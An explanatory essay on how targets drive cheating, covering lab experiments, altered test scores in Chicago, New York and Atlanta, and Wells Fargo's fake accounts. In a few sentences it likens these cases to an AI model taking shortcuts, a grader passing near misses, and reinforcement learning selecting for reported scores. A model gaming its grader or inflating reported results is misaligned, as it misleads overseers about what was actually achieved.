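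Max Bazerman and Adam Galinsky, who both worked on *Goals Gone Wild*, also co-wrote papers that were retracted. Bazerman co-wrote the one on signing, and Galinsky co-wrote the one on authenticity. The accusations of tampering are against other co-authors, who deny them. None of the three papers tested goal setting, and all three appeared after *Goals Gone Wild*. The retractions do not affect the 2004 experiment or the experiments by Cadsby, Nishioka and Welsh, who did not use data from these papers.

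The retractions weaken the case for using reminders of ethics to reduce cheating. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014), in *Conscience without cognition*, found that subtle reminders reduced dishonesty even when people had difficult goals and nobody was monitoring them. The retracted paper on signing had made a similar claim about reminders, but its authors reported in 2020, before the retraction, that they could not replicate it.

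### Which claim has the best support

The best-supported claim is that goals increase cheating, at least when money depends on reaching a known number and people report their own results. Students in the 2004 experiment lied more with a paid goal than with no goal, and Cadsby's independent team found more over-claiming with a paid target than with two other kinds of performance pay. The evidence for unpaid goals is much weaker. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) tells managers that the mere presence of goals makes unethical behaviour more likely, which is more than these experiments show.

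The claim about near misses comes second. Two separate teams found a strong pattern in the same word game, and the Canadian experiment makes miscounting an unlikely explanation. But the effect did not clearly appear when Nishioka assigned near misses at random, so it may depend on the task or on who tends to come close.

The claim that harder goals make people more tempted to cheat has the least support. Welsh's studies suggest this, but people also miss hard goals more often, which gives them more occasions to lie. An employer who sets a harder goal should still expect more false reports, whether or not people are more tempted to lie each time they fail.

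## Chicago and New York: altered test scores in ordinary schools

Teachers who alter test scores cheat in their real jobs, whereas the students in the word-puzzle experiments lied about a game in sessions where nobody could catch them. The teachers try to hide what they do, so researchers have to infer the cheating from the scores. Economists have done this for elementary schools in Chicago and high schools in New York City. In Chicago, cheating rose in weak classrooms after the city introduced penalties for low scores. In New York, teachers raised scores just below the pass mark whether or not their school was under pressure.

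### Signs of cheating in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt studied the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice reading and mathematics test that Chicago's public schools gave each spring. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to eight marked between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped and then fell back, and where pupils' answers formed unlikely patterns. They didn't have the answer sheets themselves, so they couldn't check for erasures as investigators in Georgia later did.

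If someone corrects pupils' answers, their scores go up but their knowledge doesn't, so the same pupils should gain unusually little the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classrooms in the same grade, subject and year, and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then an average 0.50, because its pupils keep what they learned. It gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.50)², or about 1.15.

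As an invented example of the unlikely patterns, suppose the correct answers to ten questions are CADBA BDAAC, and the last five questions are hard.

| Pupil | Five easy questions | Five hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C A B D A | B D A A C |
| 2 | A A D B A | B D A A C |
| 3 | C D D B C | B D A A C |
| 4 | B A D C A | B D A A C |
| 5 | C A D B A | D D C A B |

Pupils 1 to 4 all missed easy questions but got all five hard ones right. Suppose that, judging by their past scores, each had a 30% chance of getting any one hard question right. The chance of one pupil getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the chance of all four doing so is about one in 29 billion. If four strong pupils each had a 90% chance on each of five easy questions, the chance of all four getting all five right would be about one in eight.

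Jacob and Levitt did this calculation for every block of consecutive answers that pupils in a class shared, including wrong answers, and kept the least likely block. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test, how much this similarity varied from question to question, and how often pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. The calculation treats pupils' answers as independent, which isn't quite true of classmates with the same teacher. Jacob and Levitt therefore used the probabilities only to rank classrooms.

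### How many classrooms cheated

An honest class can have suspicious answers, or scores that jump and then fall back, by chance. Across most classrooms, those with more suspicious answers were only slightly more likely to have such a jump in scores. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, the jumps abruptly became far more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the gradual trend from the middle of the range to the top, and attributed the number of classrooms above it to cheating.

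Using this method, they estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year on at least one of the four tests, depending on where they set the cutoffs. They summarise the result as at least 4–5%, or about 200 classrooms a year. The figure includes cheating by administrators as well as teachers, because the answers don't show who changed them.

The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real classes' answers. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the pupils, the method caught only 4% of the altered classes. When they corrected six answers for half the pupils, it caught just over half. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of classes where they simulated the same gain from good teaching. They also left out a practice that seemed common, in which someone filled in the blanks at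 the end of pupils' tests with the same letter.

### A retest under close supervision

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's public schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under guard (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The budget covered at most 120 classrooms, and the staff retested 117 of almost 7,000.

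Of these, 51 had both suspicious answers and large gains. Another 21 had suspicious answers but no large gains, perhaps because a poor teacher had cheated to hide how little the pupils had learned. Four were chosen because of anonymous tips. For comparison, the staff also retested 17 classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers, which probably had excellent teachers, and 24 chosen at random. Jacob and Levitt had to choose before the next year's scores could show whether the gains would last.

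| Classrooms | Reading: gain since 2001 | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain since 2001 | Maths: change on retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Ordinary answers, large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
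| Random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year, so the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading within a few weeks. Pupils knew that the retest didn't count and may have tried less hard, but that should have lowered scores in every group. The drop also can't be just the usual decline after an unusually good result, because the classes with excellent teachers had also been chosen for large gains and kept nearly all of those gains.

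The retest also showed which signs of cheating were most useful. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than classes without that sign. Being in the top 1% for identical blocks of answers, the most visually striking sign, predicted a further loss of only about 3 points. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms with especially large drops.

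The retest is strong evidence that the method finds classrooms where someone inflated the scores. It supports the estimate of 4–5% less strongly, because it concentrated on extreme cases and the estimate also depends on how honest classrooms with very unusual answers would have behaved.

### Cheating after the stakes rose

Until 1996, Chicago used the Iowa test mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils read at or above the national norm. If a school on probation did not improve enough, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The city also stopped promoting pupils automatically, and from 1997 pupils in grades three and six had to reach a minimum score to move up, as pupils in grade eight already did.

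Neither probation nor the promotion rule had a statistically significant effect on cheating across all classrooms, but both did in weak classrooms. Jacob and Levitt counted a class as cheating on a test if it was in the top 5% for both score swings and suspicious answers, which was true of 1.1% of classes. For a class one standard deviation below average, their coefficients imply that probation added about 0.65 percentage points to this rate and the promotion rule about 0.43. (The paper's text gives these two figures the other way round.) Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

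The difference between weak and strong classes remained about as large when Jacob and Levitt compared classes within the same school and year. Some other citywide or school-wide change at the time is therefore unlikely to explain the before-and-after results.

Cheating also varied with how easy it was and how much it could achieve:

| Characteristic | Change in the chance of cheating on a test, in percentage points |
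| --- | --- |
| Pupils from more than one grade in the class | −0.84 |
| Teacher gives the test to their own pupils | +0.67 |
| Class's earlier scores one standard deviation lower | +0.31 |
| Ten percentage points more pupils whose scores count officially | +0.25 |
| School's pupils predominantly Black | +0.68 |
| Ten percentage points more of the school's teachers under 30 | +0.16 |

Mixed-grade classes take two different tests, so altering their answers is more work. The last two rows come from an analysis that also controlled for poverty and other features of the school. They are still correlations, so they do not show that a school's racial make-up or the age of its staff causes cheating.

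### Far below the standard or just below it

The Chicago results might suggest, but don't establish, that cheating rises steadily the further a class is from the standard. Jacob and Levitt fitted a straight line between a class's earlier achievement and its cheating, which can't show whether cheating peaked just below the standard and fell again among the very weakest classes. They also didn't compare schools just short of the 15% threshold with schools far below it.

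The 2002 working paper of *Rotten Apples* compared pupils within cheating classrooms. Those who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have had their answers changed than pupils in the top quarter (standard error 2.4). Pupils in the bottom quarter were only 1.1 points more likely than those in the top quarter (standard error 3.8).

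This fits the probation rule, under which a small increase in a pupil's score helped the school only if it moved the pupil above the national norm. However, the estimate for the weakest pupils is so imprecise that they may have received just as much help. The promotion rule had a much lower cutoff, at about the 20th percentile, which gave teachers a reason to help weaker pupils too.

### New York's missing scores

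New York's Regents exams show much more clearly what happens near a cutoff. High school students take them in subjects such as English, algebra and history, and have to pass five core exams to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, and for most of the 2000s students needed at least 55 for the most basic diploma and 65 for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers marked the exams at the students' own schools, and state rules required them to mark mathematics and science exams a second time if the score fell between 60 and 64.

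Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. A graph of the scores is smooth except around 55 and 65, where there are too few scores just below each mark and too many at or just above it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the scores to predict how many students should have scored near each mark. For example, if the curve predicted 1,000 exams between 60 and 64 but there were only 560, and there were about 440 more than predicted at or just above 65, teachers would have raised 44% of the scores that fell just short.

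Teachers raised an estimated 43.9% of scores that fell just below a pass mark, which amounted to 5.7% of all core exams.

Students could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. Correcting mistakes during second marking might explain some of it, but honest corrections would also have lowered some scores, and would not have stopped at the pass mark. In English, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, so teachers could raise a 61 to 65 with one change, while a 60 needed two. Judging by the scores, teachers seem to have been much less willing to alter a 60.

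This resembles the near-miss effect in the word puzzle, but the New York study can't show how often teachers helped students who were far below the cutoff, because its method detects only a break in the curve of scores around that point.

Teachers altered scores in every sizeable group of schools. They raised about 24% of scores just below the mark at the school in the 10th percentile, and about 56% at the school in the 90th. The practice seems to have depended on which group of teachers marked the exams. A school's earlier rate of altered scores in a subject strongly predicted its later rate if the subject's teachers had stayed, but predicted almost nothing if they had all left.

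### How the practice ended, and what it had done for students

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the altered scores. That May, the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that students had narrowly failed. Teachers had raised between 62% and 73% of such scores past 65 in June 2010, but raised only 13% to 17% a year later. In June 2012, about half the city's high schools sent exams to central sites for marking, and the share of scores raised dropped to 0.4% in those schools, compared with 12.3% in the others. By 2013 all schools used central marking, and the practice had almost disappeared.

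Because the practice of raising scores ended suddenly, Dee and colleagues could estimate how the extra points had affected students. They compared students who scored near 65 before and after the change, using students with higher scores to account for other trends. Having a score raised increased a student's chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points. The researchers roughly estimated that the practice led about 1,000 more students to graduate each year.

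Raising scores also seems to have held some students back. Most students who narrowly failed without the extra points retook the exam, and some did much better after more study. A raised score cut a student's chance of scoring 75 or more within two years by 14 percentage points. It also cut the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance.

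### Pressure or kindness

If pressure on schools had caused the cheating, it should have been more common where the pressure was greater. Dee and colleagues compared the share of narrowly failing scores that teachers raised in several situations:

| Less pressure on the school | Share raised | More pressure on the school | Share raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before federal and city accountability rules | 60.0% | After both sets of rules | 42.4% |
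| Met federal progress target the year before | 43.8% | Missed it | 44.1% |
| City grade of A or B the year before | 42.1% | City grade of D or F | 43.4% |
| No bonus scheme | 44.2% | Bonus scheme | 41.3% |

The bonus scheme is the best of these tests, because the city assigned schools to it at random. Schools could earn up to $3,000 for each unionised member of staff if they met a schoolwide target based partly on Regents pass rates, but also on attendance and graduation. A teacher who altered one exam therefore barely changed the chance of a bonus, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a large personal reward would do.

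Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Teachers also raised 37% of narrowly failing scores on optional exams such as physics and chemistry, so they were not only helping students get a basic diploma. The researchers could not prove the motive, and did not know which teachers had marked which exams. They inferred the motive largely by ruling out other explanations. Swedish evidence supports this explanation. According to *Assessments in Education* (2022), Diamond and Persson found that teachers in Sweden altered scores without any direct incentive, mainly for students who had done worse than their earlier results predicted.

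If this is right, cheating can be widespread near a cutoff even without fear of missing a target. Incentives still explain it if they include benefits to other people. Raising a 64 to a 65 can save a student from failing, but raising a 50 to a 54 doesn't help them. A teacher who cares about students therefore has the same reason to focus on near misses as one who is afraid for the school.

The New York case also doesn't closely match a model that takes shortcuts, because the students had usually taken the exam honestly and the people marking it changed the results. A closer equivalent in AI training would be a grader that passes attempts that fall just short.

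Chicago is better evidence that pressure matters, since cheating rose in weak classrooms after the city began to threaten their schools. But some teachers there may also have cheated out of kindness, because cheating in weak classrooms also rose in response to the promotion rule, which put pupils at risk of repeating a year but did not directly affect teachers' pay or jobs. Many New York teachers could add a point to an essay and think of it as generous marking. Changing a child's multiple-choice answers, as teachers did in Chicago, is harder to excuse, which may be why it was much rarer and why it took a threat to make it more common.

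## Atlanta: school targets that rose every year

Atlanta's teachers faced a threat much like the one in Chicago, but their district also raised its targets every year. Each new target started from the last reported scores, including any that staff had falsified, so a school that cheated to meet one target had to cheat more to meet the next.

In August 2010, the governor of Georgia asked three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, to find out whether staff had tampered with the 2009 state test. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reported their findings in June 2011 in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*.

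### How the district set its targets

Beverly Hall became superintendent of Atlanta's school district in 1999. She introduced targets based mainly on the state test, a multiple-choice exam for grades one to eight. The test rated each pupil as failing to meet, meeting or exceeding the state's standards. Each year the district told every school and grade how many pupils it had to move up to a higher rating, and it demanded larger gains from weak schools than from strong ones.

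The targets compared each year's pupils with the previous year's. If 60% of last year's fourth graders had met the standard in mathematics, this year's fourth graders might have to reach 63%, even if they had started the year further behind. Teachers complained that this was comparing apples to oranges. Chance alone could also change the pass rate by more than the target rose. In a grade of 60 pupils who each have a 60% chance of passing, the pass rate will typically land about six points above or below 60%.

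A school that met 70% of its targets earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000 for every employee, from the bus drivers to the principal. Its staff also sat on the stadium floor at the district's annual celebration in the Georgia Dome, while staff from less successful schools had to sit in the highest seats.

Teachers and principals at schools that missed their targets could receive poor evaluations or lose their jobs. Hall gave principals three years to meet the targets, under the slogan "No exceptions. No excuses," and replaced 90% of the principals during her time in charge.

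All of Georgia's schools also faced the federal requirement of 100% proficiency by 2014. A school where 60% of pupils were proficient in 2009 would have had to gain eight percentage points a year for five years. The federal rules focused on getting pupils up to the standard. Atlanta's targets also required schools to move pupils from meeting the standard to exceeding it, so even a school where nearly everyone passed had to keep improving.

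### How one false score raised the next target

Suppose 60% of a school's pupils pass the test, and good teaching raises the true pass rate by one point a year. The district sets each new target three points above the last reported pass rate. The table compares a school that falsifies just enough results to meet every target with one that always reports its true pass rate.

| Year | True pass rate | Target for the cheating school | Gap to falsify | Target for the honest school | Shortfall |
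| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 63% | 2 points | 63% | 2 points |
| 2 | 62% | 66% | 4 points | 64% | 2 points |
| 3 | 63% | 69% | 6 points | 65% | 2 points |
| 4 | 64% | 72% | 8 points | 66% | 2 points |
| 5 | 65% | 75% | 10 points | 67% | 2 points |

In a grade of 100 pupils, the first-year shortfall is two pupils, the kind of near miss that tempted students in the word puzzle. The honest school keeps missing by two points because the district sets its targets from its true results. By year five, the cheating school has to falsify ten passes because the district has been adding three points a year to results that were already false.

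Cheating also gets harder to stop. If the cheating school reported its real result in year six, its score would fall from 75% to 66%, which is 12 points below its new target and low enough to raise questions about the earlier scores. A new principal who had never cheated would inherit the same target. Reporting honestly from the start would have avoided this problem, but an Atlanta principal who missed the target by two points every year could still lose the job after three years.

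Wilson and colleagues described the same process. They wrote that after a few years of increases, teachers found the targets unattainable and began to cheat, and that each year's cheating then had to produce higher scores than the previous year's false ones.

Some of the real scores don't fit this gradual pattern. At Parks Middle School, where Damany Lewis taught, 24% of eighth graders passed the mathematics test in 2005 and 86% passed in 2006. This 62-point increase is far more than a school would need to meet a target a few points higher, and it gave Parks a much higher starting point for its next target.

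Suspicious gains also appeared before the targets had been rising for long. In 2001, two years after Hall arrived, almost half of the 68 elementary schools tested gained at least 30 points in at least one subject and grade. Such gains don't prove cheating, but the investigators found organised misconduct going back to that year. The rising targets may therefore better explain why cheating grew and was hard to stop than why it began.

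False scores at one school could also put pressure on another. The principal of Harper Archer Middle School noticed that many pupils arrived with high scores from elementary school but were several grade levels behind. According to a complaint the district received in 2006, the principal of Parks told staff that elementary schools were cheating and that Parks would continue to look bad unless it cheated too.

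### What the erasures revealed

Georgia's testing contractor could scan the answer sheets for erasures, which Jacob and Levitt could not do in Chicago. The contractor counted how often someone had rubbed out a wrong answer and marked the right one. The state flagged a class if its count was more than three standard deviations above the state average, with an adjustment for class size. If the counts followed a bell curve, about one class in 700 would exceed that threshold by chance.

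In 2009, 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools had more than a fifth of their classes flagged. In the rest of Georgia, only 54 of about 1,800 schools did.

Wilson and colleagues examined 56 Atlanta schools and found cheating in 44 of them. They identified 178 educators as involved, and 82 of them confessed. Not all 178 had changed answers themselves. The total includes 38 principals who, in the investigators' view, either took part in the cheating or should have known about it. The investigators also believed many more people had cheated than they could name.

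An earlier inquiry had produced no confessions. A commission set up by Atlanta's school board had hired the accounting firm KPMG to interview staff, but the district never gave KPMG the state's erasure figures, so the interviewers couldn't ask teachers to explain them. The later investigators had the figures and help from state police agents. Two governors had also told the investigators that teachers who testified honestly should not face criminal prosecution.

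### When the state watched the test

By the spring of 2010, the state had published the 2009 erasure figures, newspapers were covering the story, and the governor had ordered an inquiry. The state also sent observers to some Atlanta schools during the 2010 test. The share of flagged classes fell sharply in nearly every school that had caused concern.

| School | Classes flagged in 2009 | Classes flagged in 2010 |
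| --- | --- | --- |
| Parks Middle | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Gideons Elementary | 88.4% | 25.0% |
| Peyton Forest Elementary | 86.1% | 26.1% |
| Venetian Hills Elementary | 75.4% | 1.5% |
| West Manor Elementary | 54.9% | 28.9% |
| Cook Elementary | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| BEST Academy | 3.9% | 19.4% |

Many principals suggested that the publicity had made pupils afraid to erase anything. Wilson and colleagues objected that this assumes pupils had made the 2009 erasures themselves, which was clearly untrue at schools where staff had confessed.

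A study for the school district is further evidence against the principals' explanation. In *The Long‐Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015) estimated how many answers pupils had got right before any erasures. In grades one and two, this number fell sharply between 2009 and 2010. A fear of erasing can't explain the drop, because it wouldn't change pupils' first answers. Teachers read the questions aloud in these grades, so they could easily hint at the right answer, for instance by changing their tone. In higher grades, the number of correct first answers stayed about the same.

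The 2010 figures can't fully separate the effect of the observers from that of the publicity, but BEST Academy offers a clue. It had seemed clear of cheating in 2009, so it had no state observers in 2010. That year the district put the principal of Cook Elementary in charge of BEST. The investigators had direct evidence that this principal had coordinated cheating at Cook. The share of flagged classes then rose at BEST and fell at Cook, which now had both observers and a different principal.

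If the same principal was behind the cheating at both schools, the publicity was not enough to stop it where nobody was watching, and the amount of cheating depended on who ran a school as well as on its targets. But this is a single case, and the investigators inferred the cheating at BEST from the erasures.

### Fear, money and retaliation

Wilson and colleagues blamed three conditions for the cheating: unrealistic targets with unreasonable pressure to meet them, a culture of fear and retaliation, and leaders who valued scores and praise above ethics. They thought bonuses gave staff little reason to cheat and that fear of dismissal and public ridicule mattered much more. At one elementary school, the principal made a teacher crawl under a table during a staff meeting because the teacher's pupils had low scores.

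Much of this evidence comes from people who were explaining their own misconduct and had reason to blame their superiors. However, KPMG's interviewers had heard similar fears the year before from staff who admitted nothing, which makes the confessions more believable.

Losing a teaching job costs far more than missing a $2,000 bonus, so someone who cared only about money would also have worried more about dismissal than about the bonus. Fear of dismissal therefore doesn't settle whether people cheat because of pressure or because of the payoff. The public humiliations are better evidence that shame mattered.

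Retaliation against people who reported cheating protected it. An employee who monitored the 2009 test at Perkerson Elementary reported seeing teachers point out answers to pupils. A regional director gave him blank forms and told him to redo his report without those observations. After he reported that pupils at another school said their teacher had given them answers, the same director reprimanded him and cleared the teacher without a proper inquiry.

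At Parks, the principal got rid of a teacher who had complained about cheating and two others who had supported the complaints. An investigator hired by the district concluded in 2006 that someone had coached pupils on the topic of a writing test. The principal stayed in charge, and Hall held up the school as a model.

Dismissals could increase cheating even if no individual became more willing to cheat. If a district removes principals who report disappointing scores and keeps those who report large gains, it will tend to keep the ones who cheat. This selection resembles reinforcement learning more closely than fear of dismissal does, because it requires only that reported scores determine what is kept.

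### Why some schools cheated and others did not

The federal requirement alone can't explain why cheating was so common in Atlanta, because the rest of Georgia had to meet it too. More than half of Atlanta's schools had a fifth or more of their classes flagged, compared with about 3% of schools elsewhere. But Atlanta's targets weren't the only difference between it and many other districts, which also differed in how many of their pupils were poor. Hall's administration also applied both the targets and the threats to the whole city, so comparing Atlanta with other districts can't show which of the two mattered more.

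Evidence of cheating varied widely among Atlanta's schools. Wilson and colleagues concluded that nobody had cheated at Morris Brandon Elementary, where the state had flagged only one class. Two other elementary schools had no flagged classes in 2009. These schools may have faced easier targets, since the district asked strong schools for smaller gains. According to Sass and colleagues, the schools that the state did not investigate generally had far fewer pupils from low-income families.

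Some schools that were not investigated had pupils from similar backgrounds to those at schools where staff had cheated. Sass and colleagues suggest that better leadership, a different school culture or better teachers might explain why. Better teachers would make the targets easier to reach honestly, whereas leadership and culture could affect whether staff cheated after falling short. Nobody measured what each school could have achieved honestly, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The comparison does suggest that demanding targets and pupils who started out behind were not enough to make staff cheat at every school.

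### The defence and the courts

Hall denied taking part in any conspiracy. When the commission reported in 2010 that it had found no evidence of centrally coordinated cheating, Hall said that if the district was guilty of anything, it was "demanding high standards".

Hall's staff had also made a chart showing that scores in many schools had not risen between 2008 and 2009 despite the unusual number of erasures. They took this as a sign that cheating was not widespread. But they admitted to the state's investigators that the chart meant nothing if school staff had also cheated in 2008, because scores inflated equally in both years would show no increase.

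A better defense of the district is that some of its progress was real. Education Next's *Campbell’s Law, Cheating, and Atlanta’s NAEP Score Gains* points out that the city also made remarkable gains on low-stakes tests. These gains support the claim that some schools taught better under Hall, though they don't show that the targets were the reason.

A grand jury indicted 35 educators in 2013. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 21 of them pleaded guilty, two died before trial, and 12 went to trial, where a jury convicted 11 in April 2015. Hall was one of the two who died. Those convicted included teachers, testing coordinators, school administrators and three regional directors.

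Prosecutors had charged the educators with racketeering, an offence usually associated with organised crime. The Appeal called the charges and prison sentences unprecedented, since educators who cheat on tests more often lose their licences, pay fines or do community service. PBS reported that Judge Jerry Baxter defended severe punishment at the sentencing, saying the cheating had harmed thousands of children and was "not a victimless crime". About two weeks later he reconsidered the longest sentences and cut the regional directors' prison terms from seven years to three.

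Two of the 11 went to prison in 2018 after losing their appeals. Another, a former principal of Dobbs Elementary School, argued that prosecutors had used coerced statements against her. The Georgia Court of Appeals upheld her racketeering conviction in 2021 (Rankin, 2021, *Court upholds RICO conviction in Atlanta schools test-cheating case*), but Baxter later dropped her prison term.

The last five defendants reached an agreement with prosecutors in 2024. They apologised to Atlanta's children, gave up their appeals and accepted that the evidence was sufficient for the jury's verdicts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*. In return they stayed out of prison, but remained on probation and still had to do community service. Gerald Griggs, a lawyer for one of the two who had gone to prison, told WSB-TV that the five "were not the main ones who were cheating"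 and that the main ones had gone unpunished.

The apologies are poor evidence about why people cheated, because the defendants had to make them to avoid prison. One of the regional directors said he should have known about the cheating but had not been diligent enough. Baxter asked the two directors among the five whether Hall had put tremendous pressure on them, and called some of the apologies "a little squishy".

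### What happened to the pupils

Sass and colleagues estimated that staff had changed the answers of 7,064 pupils in 2009, out of 11,553 in flagged classes. They counted a pupil if the number of answers changed from wrong to right in any of three subjects was higher than for 95% of pupils in 2013, when cheating seemed to have ended. Some pupils erase a lot themselves, so the total probably includes a few hundred whose answers staff had not changed. It leaves out pupils whose teachers only told them the answers.

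Staff were more likely to change the answers of weaker pupils, who had more mistakes to correct. A simple comparison with other pupils would therefore have made the cheating look more harmful than it was. The researchers instead compared pupils with similar backgrounds and scores in 2010, when the state was watching. They made these comparisons across the district, within schools and within classes.

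Pupils whose answers staff had changed did worse in reading and English in later years. In reading, they lost 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to a half of what a middle school pupil typically learns in a year. In mathematics, pupils who had been in grades one and two lost 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, but the researchers found no consistent effect on older pupils. They also found little or no evidence that the cheating affected attendance or behaviour.

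One possible reason for the losses is that false scores hid which pupils needed extra help. Pupils might also have worked less hard because they thought they were doing well. Teachers who planned to change answers may also have put less effort into teaching, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the losses in reading were largest when the researchers compared pupils in the same class.

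These estimates may still be too high if the pupils whose answers staff changed were struggling in ways that the 2010 test didn't capture. They may also be too low if several years of cheating had already held those pupils back by 2010, because comparing them with others who had the same 2010 scores would leave out that earlier harm.

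## Wells Fargo and the US Army: targets known to be out of reach

Atlanta's superintendent accepted no excuses from schools that missed their targets. Leaders at the American bank Wells Fargo also pressed their staff hard, although they expected half of the bank's regions to miss their sales goals. Some staff turned to fraud, and the bank dismissed those it caught. The US Army required more days of training each year than its units had available. Officers routinely filed false reports, and their superiors expected them to.

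### Sales goals that half the regions would miss

The main source on Wells Fargo's sales targets is the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the inquiry, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling carried it out. The inquiry covered the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Each year the division's leaders wanted staff to sell more checking accounts, savings accounts, credit cards and other products.

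Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the division, and Matthew Raphaelson, who headed its planning, were responsible for the goals. Staff commonly called the goals "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to be able to meet them. A region could meet its goal partly by opening accounts that customers didn't want, so that half could include regions that would have missed their goals through honest sales alone.

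Raphaelson knew that high goals could lead to more cheating. In a 2012 email to the bank's chief risk officer, he quoted the investor Charlie Munger: "Low goals do cause lower performance and high goals increase the percentage of cheating."

Wells Fargo's goals also rose the way Atlanta's did. Each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including what regional leaders called "junk" accounts, so staff had to open even more junk accounts to show growth.

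The division passed its goals down to regions, branches and individual bankers, and ranked people at each level by how well they met their goals. Managers received daily and monthly sales rankings called "Motivator" reports. In January, the bank raised daily targets for a campaign called "Jump into January". Bankers listed friends and relatives they could sell to, and often held back accounts in December to count them in January.

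Pay depended on sales too. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter. The bonus rose to $500 for about 11 sales a day and $800 for about 13. It jumped at each level, like the target pay that encouraged over-claiming in the word-puzzle experiments. After 2010, bankers who missed their sales goals also risked a poor performance review.

### False accounts and false deposits

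Some Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, or forged customers' signatures. Others opened accounts for family members. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million over its sales practices. Staff had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

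The bank tried to discourage worthless accounts by tracking the share of new accounts that customers put money into. This share began to affect district managers' pay in 2010. Some employees then moved a customer's money from one account to another, or briefly deposited their own money, to make a new account look used. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have opened without permission and funded in this way.

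Customer surveys created another reason to cheat. One branch manager falsified customers' phone numbers and told her staff to do the same, so that nobody could call those customers and record a poor score.

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people for sales violations, roughly 1% of the division's staff each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as a sign that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only people caught in a single year, so the share who had cheated at some point was higher. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in KQED's *Investigation of Wells Fargo Sales Practices Details 'Dramatic Failure'*, said managers should have asked why they had to fire 5,300 "otherwise perfectly normal people".

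### Misconduct over time and between regions

Consultants working for the inquiry counted allegations of sales misconduct, and the dismissals and resignations that followed:

| | Spring 2007 | End of 2013 | Early 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations in the quarter | 288 | 1,469 | 958 |
| Dismissals and resignations in the quarter | 61 | 447 | 162 |

The bank also grew between 2007 and 2013, but allegations per employee nearly tripled and departures per employee quadrupled. The directors concluded that misconduct had risen as the goals became harder to reach.

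These counts also depend on how closely the bank looked for misconduct. The peak came in the quarter when the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices, which probably prompted more reports. The funding rate doesn't depend on such reports, and it fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, so the earlier rise in allegations probably reflects a real change in what staff were selling.

The reason misconduct fell after 2013 is less clear. The bank lowered its goals modestly for 2013 and 2014, but the directors judged that they were still unachievable. The bank also increased monitoring and began to tie branch bankers' pay to the funding rate, so the lower goals may not have caused the decline. A separate count that managers gave the board showed 960 dismissals in 2015 and 483 in the first five months of 2016, which suggests that the improvement may have stalled.

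Misconduct also varied by region. Los Angeles and Arizona had especially high numbers of suspicious deposits relative to their number of employees. In Arizona, a new regional head took the state from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. She held several calls a day about sales and extended the January campaign into "Fly into February" and "March into March". Tolstedt sent other regional leaders to learn from her.

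This suggests that managers could make the pressure from a bank-wide system much worse. But the West Coast division's leaders were also determined to continue its history of fast sales growth, so its goals may have been harder to reach. The comparison can't separate the effect of harder goals from that of harsher managers.

### Pressure, pay and the end of sales goals

Shearman & Sterling's lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation. Most of the employees had admitted misconduct. They often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses.

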